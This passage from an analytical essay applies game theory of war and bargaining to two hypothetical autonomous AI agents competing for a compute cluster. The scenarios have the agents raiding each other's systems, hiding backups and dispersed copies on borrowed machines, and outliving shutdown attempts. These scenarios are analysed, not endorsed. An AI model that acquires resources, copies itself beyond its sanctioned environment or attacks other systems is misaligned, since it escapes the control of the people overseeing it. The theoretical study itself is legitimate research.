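The threat of repeated small losses deters an attacker only if the attacker is patient and the victim keeps recovering. Game theorists have built models of repeated conflict in which they can vary both conditions. In these models, patience usually makes peace more likely between rivals that always recover, but often makes war more likely when the winner can permanently eliminate its rival.

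### The folk theorem

The central result about repeated games is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version for players who discount future payoffs. If two players repeat the same game without end and are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more, on average, than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to.

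"Sustain" here means that neither player can gain by departing from its strategy, even after someone has broken the pattern. A player must therefore have its own reasons to carry out the punishments it threatens, so the theorem excludes bluffs.

The simplest way to sustain cooperation is a trigger strategy, which the economist James Friedman had analyzed earlier. Both players cooperate until one deviates, then play every later round as if it were the only one.

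In an invented example, A and B compete in every round for a prize worth 100, and arming for one round costs 30. If neither arms, they split the prize and get 50 each, which is disarmed peace. If both arm, neither can beat the other, so they split the prize and get 20 each after paying to arm. This is armed peace, in which both sides settle without fighting but keep paying to arm. If only A arms, it takes the whole prize and gets 70, and B gets nothing.

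In a single round, A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both arm. If the game repeats, both can start out disarmed and threaten to arm forever once the other has armed. An agent that arms first gains 20 once and loses 30 in every later round. With a discount factor of p, those later losses add up to 30p/(1 − p), which is at least 20 if p is at least 0.40. Two agents more patient than that can both stay disarmed, although neither can destroy the other.

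The punishment need not last forever. In the proof by Fudenberg and Maskin, two players respond to a deviation by holding each other to low payoffs for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperate again. A player that fails to do its share of the punishing can be punished too. Two agents could therefore return to cooperation after a raid.

All of this depends on the victim surviving to punish the attacker. That is guaranteed when neither side can be destroyed, so the theorem seems to fit such agents better than it fits states, which can sometimes destroy each other.

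### Why patience can favor war

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models repeated conflict in which the loser of a fight drops out for good. Two rivals compete for a prize in every round. Each first pays for arms, because neither trusts the other to disarm and no court can enforce a promise to do so. They then either agree on a division of the prize or fight. A fight destroys part of that round's prize. The winner takes what is left, and then the whole prize in every later round without having to arm again.

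Let D be the value that a fight destroys and E the two sides' combined arming costs per round. The rivals can divide the prize in any way they like, so they will settle whenever settling leaves more for the two of them together. In the first round they pay E in either case, but fighting loses them D. From the second round on, fighting saves E per round, because the winner has nobody left to arm against. The total saving is

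pE + p²E + p³E + … = pE/(1 − p)

They therefore fight if pE/(1 − p) is greater than D. Solving for p gives

p > p* = D/(E + D)

If each side spends 30 on arming and a fight destroys 30, p* is 30/(60 + 30), or one third. At a discount factor of 0.75, each side expects 155 from fighting and 80 from settling. Even a fight that destroyed nearly all of a prize of 100 would raise p* only to about 0.62.

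Patient players are more inclined to fight in this model because the losses from war fall in one round, while armed peace requires both sides to spend resources on arms in every round, and a patient player gives more weight to that later spending. The effect is stronger if the rivals can choose how much to arm, since the winner of a fight gains the whole future stream of prizes. When a fight destroys half the round's prize, the arming levels they choose more than double as p rises from 0.9 to 0.95. In a laboratory test by McBride and Skaperdas, subjects also fought more often when the game was likely to last longer.

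The result is consistent with the folk theorem, because trigger strategies rely on punishment in later rounds and a loser that has dropped out cannot punish.

This argument holds even if the loser survives, as long as a fight today shifts future strength toward the winner in a way that a settlement does not. McBride and Skaperdas cite their own earlier work, in which a side drops out only after losing several small fights, with much the same result. If B survived as a few copies on borrowed machines but never again had the means to contest the cluster, A would have won as completely as if it had destroyed B. So the folk theorem applies again only if the loser can recover as well as survive.

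Rivals may keep fighting even if the loser always recovers, when the only peace available is an armed one. Suppose the loser returns at full strength after one round. A fight then destroys 30 and saves 60p in arming costs, where p is the discount factor, so two rivals with a discount factor above 0.5 would rather fight than maintain an armed peace. They would face the same choice each time the loser returned, so the conflict would be chronic, and patience would make it more likely. Whether they can avoid it depends on whether they can reach a better arrangement than armed peace.

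### Three assumptions about elimination

*The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023, revised September 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, presents a model that allows for disarmament. Two countries compete in each round for a resource worth R. Each buys arms, which last one round, and its chance of winning a fight equals its share of all the arms. After seeing each other's arms, the countries either split the resource in proportion to their arms or fight. A share θ of the resource survives a fight.

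In some rounds, the winner of a fight can eliminate the loser at an extra cost X. Both countries know before each round whether elimination will be possible. A winner that eliminates the loser takes all of R without arming until the loser returns, which happens with probability γ in each later round. If γ is zero, elimination is permanent.

#### No elimination

If elimination is impossible, patient countries can sustain disarmed peace. The condition is

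θ ≤ 2/(4 − 3p)

To see where it comes from, suppose one country secretly buys a few guns while the other has none. It wins for certain at almost no cost and gets θR. After that both arm and fight in every round, which leaves each with θR/4 on average. Weighted by the discount factor, this has to come to no more than the R/2 per round that peace provides:

R/2 ≥ (1 − p)θR + pθR/4

If fights destroy nothing, disarmed peace requires p to be at least two thirds. If fights destroy half the resource or more, it holds even between countries with no patience.

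When the condition fails, the countries can still settle in armed peace, and they may need very few arms. With R at 100, fights that destroy nothing and a discount factor of 0.5, the paper's formula gives arms worth about 2.8 per side, compared with 25 if the game were played only once. A small arsenal is enough here because it removes the other side's temptation to win everything with very few arms.

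#### Permanent elimination

If the winner can remove its rival for good, the temptation is much larger. A country that breaks a disarmed peace when the opportunity comes pays X once and then has the whole resource forever. As long as the winner would want to use the option, disarmed peace requires

X ≥ θR + (2p − 1)R/(2(1 − p))

The right side grows without limit as p approaches 1. For example, suppose R is 100, a fight destroys 30 percent of it, and the opportunity to eliminate comes up in one round out of ten. At a discount factor of 0.9, disarmed peace holds only if elimination costs at least 470. If it costs between about 207 and 470, the countries can avoid war only by arming whenever the opportunity arises. If it costs less than that, they cannot avoid war. At a discount factor of 0.99, the cost below which war is unavoidable rises to about 4,500.

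For any fixed cost of elimination, war is unavoidable if the countries are patient enough. They cooperate as long as neither can eliminate the other and fight one war when the opportunity comes, after which the survivor lives in peace. As p approaches 1, each country's expected payoff falls to R/4 per round, half of what it would have received under disarmed peace, mainly because both arm so heavily for the war.

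#### Temporary elimination

If the loser eventually returns, extreme patience works in favor of peace again. A country that breaks a disarmed peace when it could eliminate its rival gets the resource to itself for a while, after which the rival comes back and punishes it. Disarmed peace survives this temptation if

R/2 ≥ (1 − p)W + p²γV/(1 − p + pγ)

where W = θR − X + pR/(1 − p + pγ) is the discounted value of winning and holding the resource until the loser returns, and V is the average payoff per round once the countries are at war with each other. As p approaches 1, the first term on the right disappears and the second approaches V. Since V is then no more than a quarter of R, peace is clearly better. Setting γ to zero gives back the condition for permanent elimination.

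Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that countries below that level of patience cycle between war and peace when eliminating a rival takes few resources and fights are not too destructive. The countries keep the peace until one could eliminate the other, and then they fight. The winner stays in control until the loser returns and the cycle restarts.

The table applies their conditions to one set of invented values, in which R is 100, fights destroy 30 percent of it, and elimination costs 100 and is possible in one round out of ten. In the last row, the loser has a 1 percent chance of returning each round, so it stays away for 100 rounds on average.

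| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No elimination | disarmed peace | disarmed peace | disarmed peace |
| Permanent elimination | disarmed peace | one decisive war | one decisive war |
| Temporary elimination | disarmed peace | cycles of peace and war | disarmed peace |

In the last row, the countries go to war when patience is 0.9, but not when it is 0.5 or 0.999. At 0.5 they care too little about the future to accept the immediate losses of eliminating a rival. At 0.9 they care about the next few dozen rounds, when the loser will probably be away, but hardly about the rounds after it returns. At 0.999 they care about those later rounds too, so war is no longer worthwhile.

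Two agents that can defeat but not destroy each other belong in that row, so the model does not predict chronic conflict between them. It predicts chronic conflict for agents whose planning horizon is shorter than the time a defeated rival is likely to take to return. Caro-Burnett and colleagues also find that when fights destroy little, a higher chance that the loser returns makes open war less likely.

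In this model, countries sometimes do better by fighting now and then, because keeping the peace would require them to arm very heavily at every opportunity. A burst of arming need not mean that war is coming. If the value of the resource changes from round to round, countries that are only moderately patient may have to arm when it is high, because the temptation to seize the resource is greater, and can disarm when it falls. If a chip shortage made the cluster especially valuable, A and B might both build up their means of attack, and this buildup could keep either from seizing it.

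### Restoration time

The invented example with a prize of 100 can show how quickly an agent has to recover. Suppose that a lone armer, besides taking the prize, puts its rival out of action for the next k rounds. It gets 70 in the first round and 100 in each of the k rounds after that. Then the rival returns at full strength, both arm, and each gets 20 per round from then on. Disarmed peace holds if

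50/(1 − p) ≥ 70 + 100(p + p² + … + p^k) + 20p^(k+1)/(1 − p)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p and collecting terms gives

80p^(k+1) − 30p ≥ 20

If the rival returns in the next round, k is 0 and p must be at least 0.40, as in the simple trigger strategy. The minimum p rises to 0.72 if the rival misses one round and 0.87 if it misses three. If it never returns, the first term vanishes and no value of p satisfies the condition.

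For an AI agent, k is the time it needs to restore itself from backup and compete again. Suppose a round is one day and both agents have a daily discount factor of 0.999, so a payoff a year away counts for about 69 percent as much as one today. Disarmed peace then holds if a defeated agent can compete again within 469 days. At a daily discount factor of 0.99, a payoff a year away counts for less than 3 percent as much, and the limit falls to 46 days.

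An agent that can move to other rented machines within days is well inside both limits. An agent that has to build a replacement for one of the largest data centers would need almost two years, according to Epoch AI's construction figures, and would exceed both. Two agents that are equally patient and equally impossible to destroy could therefore differ in whether they are safe to leave undefended.

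The longer a rival takes to recover, the more tempting it is to attack. If A needs one round to recover and B needs three, B will keep a disarmed peace at a discount factor of 0.72 or higher, but A will keep it only at 0.87 or higher. At 0.80 the peace fails because B's backups are too slow. B would then gain from faster backups even if it never used them, provided that A knew about them. A might gain as well, since at 0.80 each could get 50 per round instead of 20.

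In the example, the loser is absent for a fixed time and then recovers fully. In the model of Caro-Burnett and colleagues, the loser returns by chance, and neither side can influence the odds. A real agent would try to return sooner, while its opponent hunted for its remaining copies or took over its former suppliers and customers. Caro-Burnett and colleagues expect their main results to hold even if such efforts changed the chance of return, as long as the winner still had something to gain from elimination. For A and B, though, these efforts might decide whether k is a few days or a few years, which in the example determines whether they stay at peace or go to war.

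### How the option to attack limits disarmament

In the models so far, agreements fail because someone is too impatient or because the loser stays away too long. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) describes another obstacle, which is that states need arms to keep an agreement safe. In each period, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms can deter attack or take territory, and they also influence who gets their way in other disputes. The states can cooperate by arming less, but only down to what Fearon calls a "war constraint", below which one of them would do better by attacking.

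A state that arms to deter an attack has to pay for the arms, which makes peace worth less to it and attacking slightly more attractive. Its opponent then has to arm more to deter it, which lowers the value of peace for the opponent too. This inefficiency does not require either side to be unsure of the other's intentions, although such uncertainty is the usual explanation for arms races between states that would both be content with the status quo. According to Fearon's published correction to the article, when one state comes to value territory more, the other's level of arms also tends to rise.

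If A and B agreed to limit their tools for breaking into the cluster, they might have to set the limit well above zero, because below some level either could gain enough from a sudden build-up to make a raid worthwhile.

That level depends heavily on how much of an advantage an attacker needs. Fearon worked this out in an earlier draft, *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), for arms that accumulate from one period to the next. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, and the loser is permanently eliminated. Two equal states that are patient enough and value conquest enough build up until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. This happens when each state's arms reach the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1). The states stop at 3 units each if an attacker needs a 50 percent advantage, since 4 against 3 is not enough, and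 at 11 each if it needs only 10 percent.

Patience does not always favor war when elimination is permanent. In this version of the 2011 draft's model, patient states end up in a stable armed peace. McBride and Skaperdas get a different result because both sides in their model pay for arms in every round, so war offers a permanent saving. In the draft, arms last forever and need no upkeep, so there is nothing left to save once both arsenals are complete. When the odds of winning vary gradually with the balance of arms, the states may fight at the outset if building up to a stable level would be too expensive, and the effect of patience becomes indeterminate.

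Computer attack tools are probably closer to arms that need constant renewal. A way into B's systems stops working when B repairs the flaw, so A would have to keep searching for new flaws and B would have to keep repairing them. If so, armed peace between agents would keep using up resources. That strengthens the case for fighting if a rival can be disabled for a long time, and makes disarmed peace more valuable if both sides recover quickly.

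### What the models assume

The models identify which outcomes rational players could sustain but do not predict which one they will reach. In the example, armed peace is an equilibrium at every discount factor, including those at which disarmed peace is also an equilibrium. If A expects B to arm, A should arm too, and both may be stuck at 20 per round when 50 is available. Caro-Burnett and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that diplomacy always finds the best equilibrium. Their results therefore describe the most peace that two rivals could hope for. Agents that cannot communicate, or have no reason to believe each other, could do worse.

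Each player also has to see what the other has done. Caro-Burnett and colleagues assume that players observe each other's arms exactly, because states have intelligence services. Fudenberg and Maskin note that if players cannot observe each other's moves directly and results depend partly on chance, even two players may not get close to every outcome the theorem allows, however patient they are. An AI agent's means of attack are largely software on its own machines, which outsiders can't count as they can count missile silos in satellite images.

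Doubt about who carried out a raid makes peace harder to sustain. Suppose that in the example B recovers by the next round but can identify A as the raider only half the time, and otherwise keeps cooperating. A's expected payoff after a raid is then 35 per round, halfway between 20 and 50, and the discount factor needed for disarmed peace rises from 0.40 to 0.57.

The game must also have no known last round. If A and B both know when their rivalry ends, neither can be punished later for arming in the last round, so both arm. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can survive in a long game with a fixed end if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other does not follow ordinary incentives. Without such doubts, a company that announced its agent's retirement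 date could undermine an existing peace, unless the replacement took over the same aims and commitments.

The results are mostly for two players. With three or more, Fudenberg and Maskin's result requires an extra condition that lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment. Neither Caro-Burnett and colleagues nor McBride and Skaperdas model alliances. A third agent might occupy the cluster while A and B fought over it, which would make war less attractive to both. Or it might help A find B's backups in return for a share of the machines, which could keep B out of action for much longer than A could alone.

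## Models of bargaining and whether fighting is pointless

When A and B fight over the cluster, both lose resources in the fighting, and afterwards one of them holds the cluster or they share it. They could have agreed on such an outcome beforehand and avoided those losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. If both sides lose resources by fighting, there should be a bargain they both prefer to it, so anyone who explains a war has to explain why the two sides missed that bargain.

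### The range of acceptable bargains

Let x be A's share of the cluster and s the chance that A would win a fight for all of it. The fight costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both measured as fractions of the cluster's value. A then expects s − cA from fighting, and B expects 1 − s − cB. Both prefer a split to a fight if

s − cA < x < s + cB

If A has a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A expects 0.5 from a fight and B expects 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting would. The losses from fighting create this range, so some bargain exists even when the odds are very lopsided. Fearon's result needs only mild assumptions: there is a true chance of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake; and the prize is finely divisible.

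This model assumes that one fight settles the matter for good, but an agent that always recovers can lose and then contest the cluster again. Suppose that A and B fight twice, each time over half of the cluster's value, with the same odds and the same costs per fight. A then expects 0.4 from fighting and B expects 0.2, so the range of splits that both prefer to fighting widens to those that give A between 0.4 and 0.8. Mutual invulnerability can therefore increase what both sides would save by bargaining. Whether they reach a bargain depends on the obstacles that Fearon identifies: private information, commitment problems and, less convincingly in his view, indivisible stakes.

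### Private information

If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 80 percent, each expects 0.7 from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents with the same information would agree on the odds, so they can disagree like this only if one side knows something the other doesn't.

War is possible even if both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning and a fight would cost it 0.1, but it doesn't know B's cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. A makes one demand, and B either accepts or fights. A does best on average by demanding 0.7, although B will then fight one time in three. A's average payoff is about 0.63, compared with 0.6 if it demanded 0.6, which B would always accept.

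A can't solve this by asking B how much it minds fighting, because B would say it doesn't mind even if it does. B's claim becomes believable only if B backs it with something a weaker agent wouldn't risk, and such actions can start a war. B could also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have helped them defeat it. B would have the same problem if its advantage were a flaw in A's systems that A hadn't discovered, because A could repair the flaw as soon as B demonstrated it.

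Two AI systems may know that neither can be destroyed and still not know how badly an attack would hurt the other. A may not know whether B needs a day or a year to recover, how much an outage would set back B's aims, or whether B's spare copies are usable. B has reasons to exaggerate its resilience and to hide the backups that would prove it. Since both would survive, A can more safely find out with a small raid, so private information is more likely to lead to repeated probing than to one decisive war.

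### Commitment problems and indivisible stakes

Fearon illustrates one commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't help, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to retaliate. Mutual invulnerability removes this obstacle. If the victim recovers soon enough, the folk theorem applies again, and the threat of retaliation can sustain peace.

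A large advantage from striking first can still undermine a one-time bargain. Suppose A wins 75 percent of the fights that it starts and 50 percent of those that B starts, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 percent of the cluster by fighting. A will hold back only if it gets at least 65 percent of the cluster, and B only if A gets no more than 60 percent. No split satisfies both, although both would prefer many splits to a fight. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often this large, and thinks they more often narrow the range of acceptable splits and make other problems worse. Surprise may matter more between agents that attack through unknown software flaws, but the advantage lasts only until the victim recovers.

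Even if neither side can be destroyed, a side that expects its position to decline still has a motive to fight before that happens. Fearon argues that a declining state fears having to accept a worse peace later, even if it expects no attack.

The prize can also strengthen whoever holds it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the improved position to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both had clearly wished to avoid. The cluster is such a prize because A could use its share to prepare the next attack. Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the odds of winning by a large amount. Computing time is divisible, so A and B could trade it hour by hour and adjust, but they could not do that with a single secret that gives its holder access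 to everything.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war because the parties can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to distribute construction contracts among families. Mutual invulnerability doesn't change whether a prize can be divided, but it lets the loser of a lottery recover and reopen the dispute at any time. The winner therefore needs another reason to expect the loser to respect the draw.

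### When fighting brings only costs

In all these cases, something prevents the two sides from recognizing a good bargain or relying on it. In other models, the sides fight even without such an obstacle. Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, modeled a union and a firm that negotiate a wage, with the union deciding in each period whether to strike. Although both are rational and know everything relevant about each other, in some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before they agree. Fernandez and Glazer suggested that the result also applied to tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general.

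*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studies a more general version, in which the two sides play some other game whenever they fail to agree. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) builds on this work to model war. In its version both sides can hurt each other, whereas in the strike model only the union can hurt the other side.

Slantchev deliberately made his assumptions unfavorable to war. Two states bargain over a permanent division of some benefit. One proposes a division, and the game ends if the other accepts. If the other rejects it, either state may fight for a round, and then the state that rejected it makes a proposal. Both states know that fighting only lowers payoffs. Keeping the peace and the existing division is always an equilibrium, but in other equilibria the states fight for a time and then settle on terms they could have had at the start.

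They fight because each expects the worst available settlement if it stops first. Suppose A and B get 0.5 each per round in peace, either can hold the other down to 0.1 by fighting, and both have a discount factor of 0.95. With equal discount factors, Slantchev's formula for the lowest share that a player can be made to accept is

v + (q − v)/(1 + p)

where q is the player's peace payoff, v the payoff to which its opponent can hold it, and p the discount factor. Here that is 0.1 + 0.4/1.95, or about 0.31. By the same reasoning, the most A can get is about 0.69.

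Now suppose both sides expect to fight for five rounds, getting nothing in any of them, and then to split the benefit equally. The five lost rounds reduce the value of the settlement by 23 percent, since 0.95 to the fifth power is 0.77, so fighting and then settling is worth about 0.39 to each side. An immediate equal split would be worth 0.5 to each. But if A makes a serious offer early, B treats A as the party that gave in and holds A to 0.31. A therefore prefers to keep fighting, and B does too for the same reason.

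Under Proposition 3.1 in Slantchev's article, any division strictly between the two limits can follow a period of fighting if the players are patient enough. Players with a discount factor of 0.95 are not patient enough to sustain the whole range after five rounds of total loss. A will keep fighting only if its later share, discounted for the lost rounds, is worth at least 0.31, which requires a share of about 0.39. The possible splits therefore run from roughly 0.39 to 0.61, compared with about 0.32 to 0.68 after a single lost round. Five lost rounds at a discount factor of 0.99 allow nearly the same range as one lost round at 0.95.

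If the fighting ends in an equal split, it can last up to nine rounds at a discount factor of 0.95 and about 50 rounds when the sides are more patient, at 0.99. The most it can waste is nearly the same in both cases, just under 40 percent of what immediate peace would be worth, because beyond that point either side would rather give in.

This model fits mutual invulnerability better than most, because neither side ever drops out. Its results depend on how badly each side can hurt the other. If A and B could hold each other only to 0.4 instead of 0.1, the possible settlements would run from about 0.45 to 0.55, and they would tolerate no more than one round of total loss. Agents that are hard to hurt would have little reason to fear a bad settlement, and so little reason to keep fighting.

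Survival alone therefore also gives an agent no bargaining power. Slantchev points out that in August 1945 Japan still had more than two million men under arms and held its main islands. In his account, its leaders surrendered when they stopped believing that they could inflict enough losses on an invading army to win better terms. He attributes this change more to the Soviet declaration of war than to the atomic bombs, though this is disputed. An agent with thousands of hidden copies would be in a similar position if it could no longer reach anything its rival valued.

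The model shows that such a war is possible but not that it is likely. Peace is also an equilibrium under the same conditions, and Slantchev concedes that so many equilibria make the theory hard to test. He offers his historical cases only as illustrations. The war also requires each side to expect harsh terms if it makes an early offer. Slantchev thinks they could come to expect this if they were unsure of each other and took an offer as a sign of weakness. He argues that in Vietnam, both the United States and the North believed that ending the war early would give the other an undue advantage in the negotiations.

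### Holding out for better terms

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998), patience also gives a state more to gain from holding out for better terms, because it will enjoy them for a long time. Two states first have to choose between two deals and then keep the one they chose. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one, so each can hold out in the hope that the other will concede. As in other repeated games, though, a patient state is less tempted to break the deal afterwards.

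In an example from Fearon, each side gets 1 per year from the deal it prefers and nothing from the other deal, and loses 5 per year while there is no deal. In the least efficient equilibrium, the expected delay in years is 1 divided by the annual discount rate times the two sides' combined yearly loss. If both discount the future by 10 percent a year, the expected delay is one year, with about a 63 percent chance of agreement within that year. If they discount it by 1 percent, the expected delay is ten years.

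The delay also rises to ten years if the discount rate stays at 10 percent but each side loses only 0.5 per year without a deal. In Slantchev's model, by contrast, agents that are hard to hurt have less reason to fight, because a weaker power to hurt brings the possible settlements closer together. In Fearon's example, the two deals stay as far apart as before, and each side just loses less while it waits. Agents with good backups might therefore settle quickly when they can adjust the terms, but tolerate a very long standoff when they can't.

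Fearon notes limits to this result. When the parties can offer any division and know each other's payoffs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement, however patient they are. Private information can cause long delays, since a side may hold out to show that it can withstand the delay. A and B could divide the cluster's computing time into hours, which favors a quick agreement. A standoff would be more likely over who controls the cluster's security system.

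A deadline can end such a standoff. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, similar deadlines passed without agreement. A and B could also benefit from a deadline, provided it ended only their negotiations and not their whole relationship.

### Inspecting copies and binding promises

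AI agents may be able to prove things about themselves that states can't. The 2022 series of posts *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, applies bargaining theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. In one of the posts, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton adapts Fearon's explanations for conflict and considers which of these causes AGIs could overcome.

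If agents can prove how strong they are, they may all have a reason to do so. The strongest would prove it to get better terms. Others would then take silence as a sign of weakness, so the next strongest would prove its strength too, and so on. The argument fails if proving strength also exposes a vulnerability. For example, B might be unable to show how quickly it recovers without showing A where its backups are.

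Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this problem. B would reveal its strength and its secrets only if A had first committed to accept a settlement that reflected B's true strength and not to use the secrets against B. Clifton reports that, according to a 2022 paper by DiGiovanni and Clifton, agents able to make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium, in which they waste nothing on conflict. In practice, A and B could each send a copy of itself to a sealed computer, where the copies would inspect each other and send back only the information needed for a bargain. Neither agent would learn the other's secrets if the computer was really sealed and both copies were deleted afterwards.

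Code could also make promises binding. If A promised never to arm, B could exploit the promise, but A could instead run a program that stayed disarmed only if B's program contained a matching condition. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) credits the idea of these conditional commitments to Kalai and colleagues (2010), and notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which each player gains by betraying the other. It also warns that these schemes require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Clifton describes another possibility, a "value handshake", in which the agents build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

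Having dispersed copies makes an agent harder to eliminate, but it also makes these promises harder to trust. A can inspect the copy that B provides, but B has several hundred others, and some may run different code. A backup that B made before the treaty does not contain the promise, and B could restart it after an attack or claim that it had to. To be sure of B, A would need to know about every copy and backup, and that knowledge would help A destroy B. The agents might get around this by placing the treaty's safeguards in the cluster's hardware, so that any copy using the machines would have to comply.

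Clifton lists other reasons why inspection could fail. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and an agent that stopped to do it might fall behind its rival. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's inner workings. Some agents may also be so complex that others can predict their actions only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power, and even then it may be hard to verify that the agents have revealed everything relevant. Partial progress could make matters worse, because an agent whose threats have become more credible may make more of them.

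Even agents that can bind themselves perfectly may make conflicting commitments. In the earlier example, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. Suppose A commits to fight if it gets less than 0.65, while B simultaneously commits to fight if it gets less than 0.4. Either demand would have been acceptable alone, but together they add up to 1.05, so the agents fight. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of commitments, in which agents whose first commitments conflict have agreed to try another way of bargaining before they carry out their threats. This works only if both agents include such a fallback before making their demands.

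### Whether capable agents would settle at once

There is a good case that very capable agents would not fight at all. Fighting destroys value, and both sides could see this at least as well as an outside observer. Computing power is easy to divide, and agents that exchange messages in milliseconds could consider thousands of offers before either launched an attack. If conditional disclosure works, private information need not prevent a settlement. The wars in Slantchev's model also look avoidable between such agents. Midway through the five-round fight, A and B could both gain by ending it together on equal terms. They would need only a way to propose this that neither took as a sign of weakness.

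Clifton thinks rational agents would be unlikely to settle into a wasteful equilibrium when a better one was available, so he leaves the possibility out of his main discussion. Slantchev's whole explanation of war depends on that possibility. Neither can say how often it would happen. Clifton gives no detailed argument for his estimate, and Slantchev proves only that such equilibria exist. Human negotiators do hold out even when doing so hurts them badly, but they usually know much less about each other than the players in Slantchev's model do. How often AI agents would do the same probably depends on what they have learned to expect from one another. Two agents trained or deployed separately might have no shared idea of a fair split, and an agent that had learned to exploit every concession would give its rival good reason not to offer one first.

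Intelligence also doesn't guarantee that an agent dislikes conflict. Clifton warns that training could produce spiteful preferences, for example by rewarding agents for beating their opponents rather than for doing well. If A and B each count every unit the other loses as half a unit gained, the bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.7 shrinks to about 0.57 to 0.63. If they count it as a full unit, the range disappears. Clifton considers such extreme preferences unlikely, but milder ones still leave less room for error in the rest of the bargaining.

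Immediate settlement therefore seems most plausible when the agents can divide the prize finely, verify each other's claims and promises, and care mainly about their own results. Verification would often fail between dispersed agents that hide their backups. Even a deal reached without fighting would depend on what each agent could do to the other. If A found a way to reduce its own cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.02, it would refuse any share of the cluster below 0.58, though it would previously have accepted 0.51. So B would need to keep its ability to hurt A, even if it never used it.

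## Models of competition over growth and resource share

An agent's ability to hurt its rival depends on its resources, which can grow. B may have enough machines and money today to make A regret a raid, but if A grows faster for twenty years, any harm B can do may hardly matter to it. Rivals that cannot destroy each other therefore have a reason to compete over growth. The one that grows faster could gain, without fighting, most of what victory would have brought it.

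### Growth rates and shares

A resource share is one side's fraction of the total resources that the rivals hold. Suppose A and B start out equal, and A grows at a rate g1 and B at a rate g2, compounded continuously. After t years, A has e^(g1t) times its original resources and B has e^(g2t) times. A's share is then

e^(g1t) / (e^(g1t) + e^(g2t)) = 1 / (1 + e^((g2 − g1)t))

Given their starting shares, how the resource shares of systems A and B change depends only on the difference between their growth rates. If both start at 50 percent and A grows at a continuously compounded rate of 20 percent a year while B grows at 30, A's share falls to 27 percent after 10 years, 12 percent after 20 and 0.7 percent after 50.

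A still grows, to about 55 times what it started with after 20 years, but B grows to about 403 times. The formula assumes that both rates stay constant for decades, which is unlikely. A could catch up if B ran short of chips or electricity first.

### Single losses and lasting cuts

Suppose both agents grow at 30 percent a year and B destroys half of A's resources. A needs one doubling time, ln 2/0.3 or about 2.3 years, to regain what it lost. If the two started with equal resources, the attack cuts A's share of the total to one third. The share stays there as long as their growth rates are equal, because B keeps growing while A recovers.

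If B instead permanently cuts A's growth from 30 percent to 20 percent, A loses nothing at first, but its share falls toward zero. After about seven years it is down to one third, the same share it would have had after losing half its machines at once, and it keeps falling. An agent that plans only a few years ahead would prefer the cut in growth, while a patient one would prefer to lose half its machines.

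One side can lose a chronic conflict even if both sides recover from every attack, because repeated small losses have the same effect as a cut in growth. If B destroys 10 percent of A's resources every year and loses nothing, A's annual growth falls from 30 percent to about 19.5 percent. A recovers from each attack in about four months, but if the two sides start out even, A holds only 11 percent of their combined resources after 20 years. If B also loses 10 percent a year, both grow more slowly and the split stays even.

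With less than 1 percent of the resources, A would survive but could not outbid B for machines, and it might have trouble threatening any loss that would matter to B. For B, this is almost as good as having eliminated A. Both sides therefore face the same temptation as in models of repeated conflict where elimination is possible, because whoever gets far enough ahead no longer has to fear much punishment.

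It may be hard to slow an agent's growth permanently by attacking its computers, since backups preserve its data and methods. Cutting off its access to chips, electricity or customers could do more lasting harm than the estimated financial losses from the outage would suggest.

### Preventive attacks on a rival that recovers

If A can see its share falling, it may want to attack while it is still strong. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain several apparently different kinds of war, including preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over things that strengthen whoever holds them. Such shifts can come from unequal economic growth. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state cannot calm its rival with a promise, because the promise will be worthless once the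 rising state is dominant.

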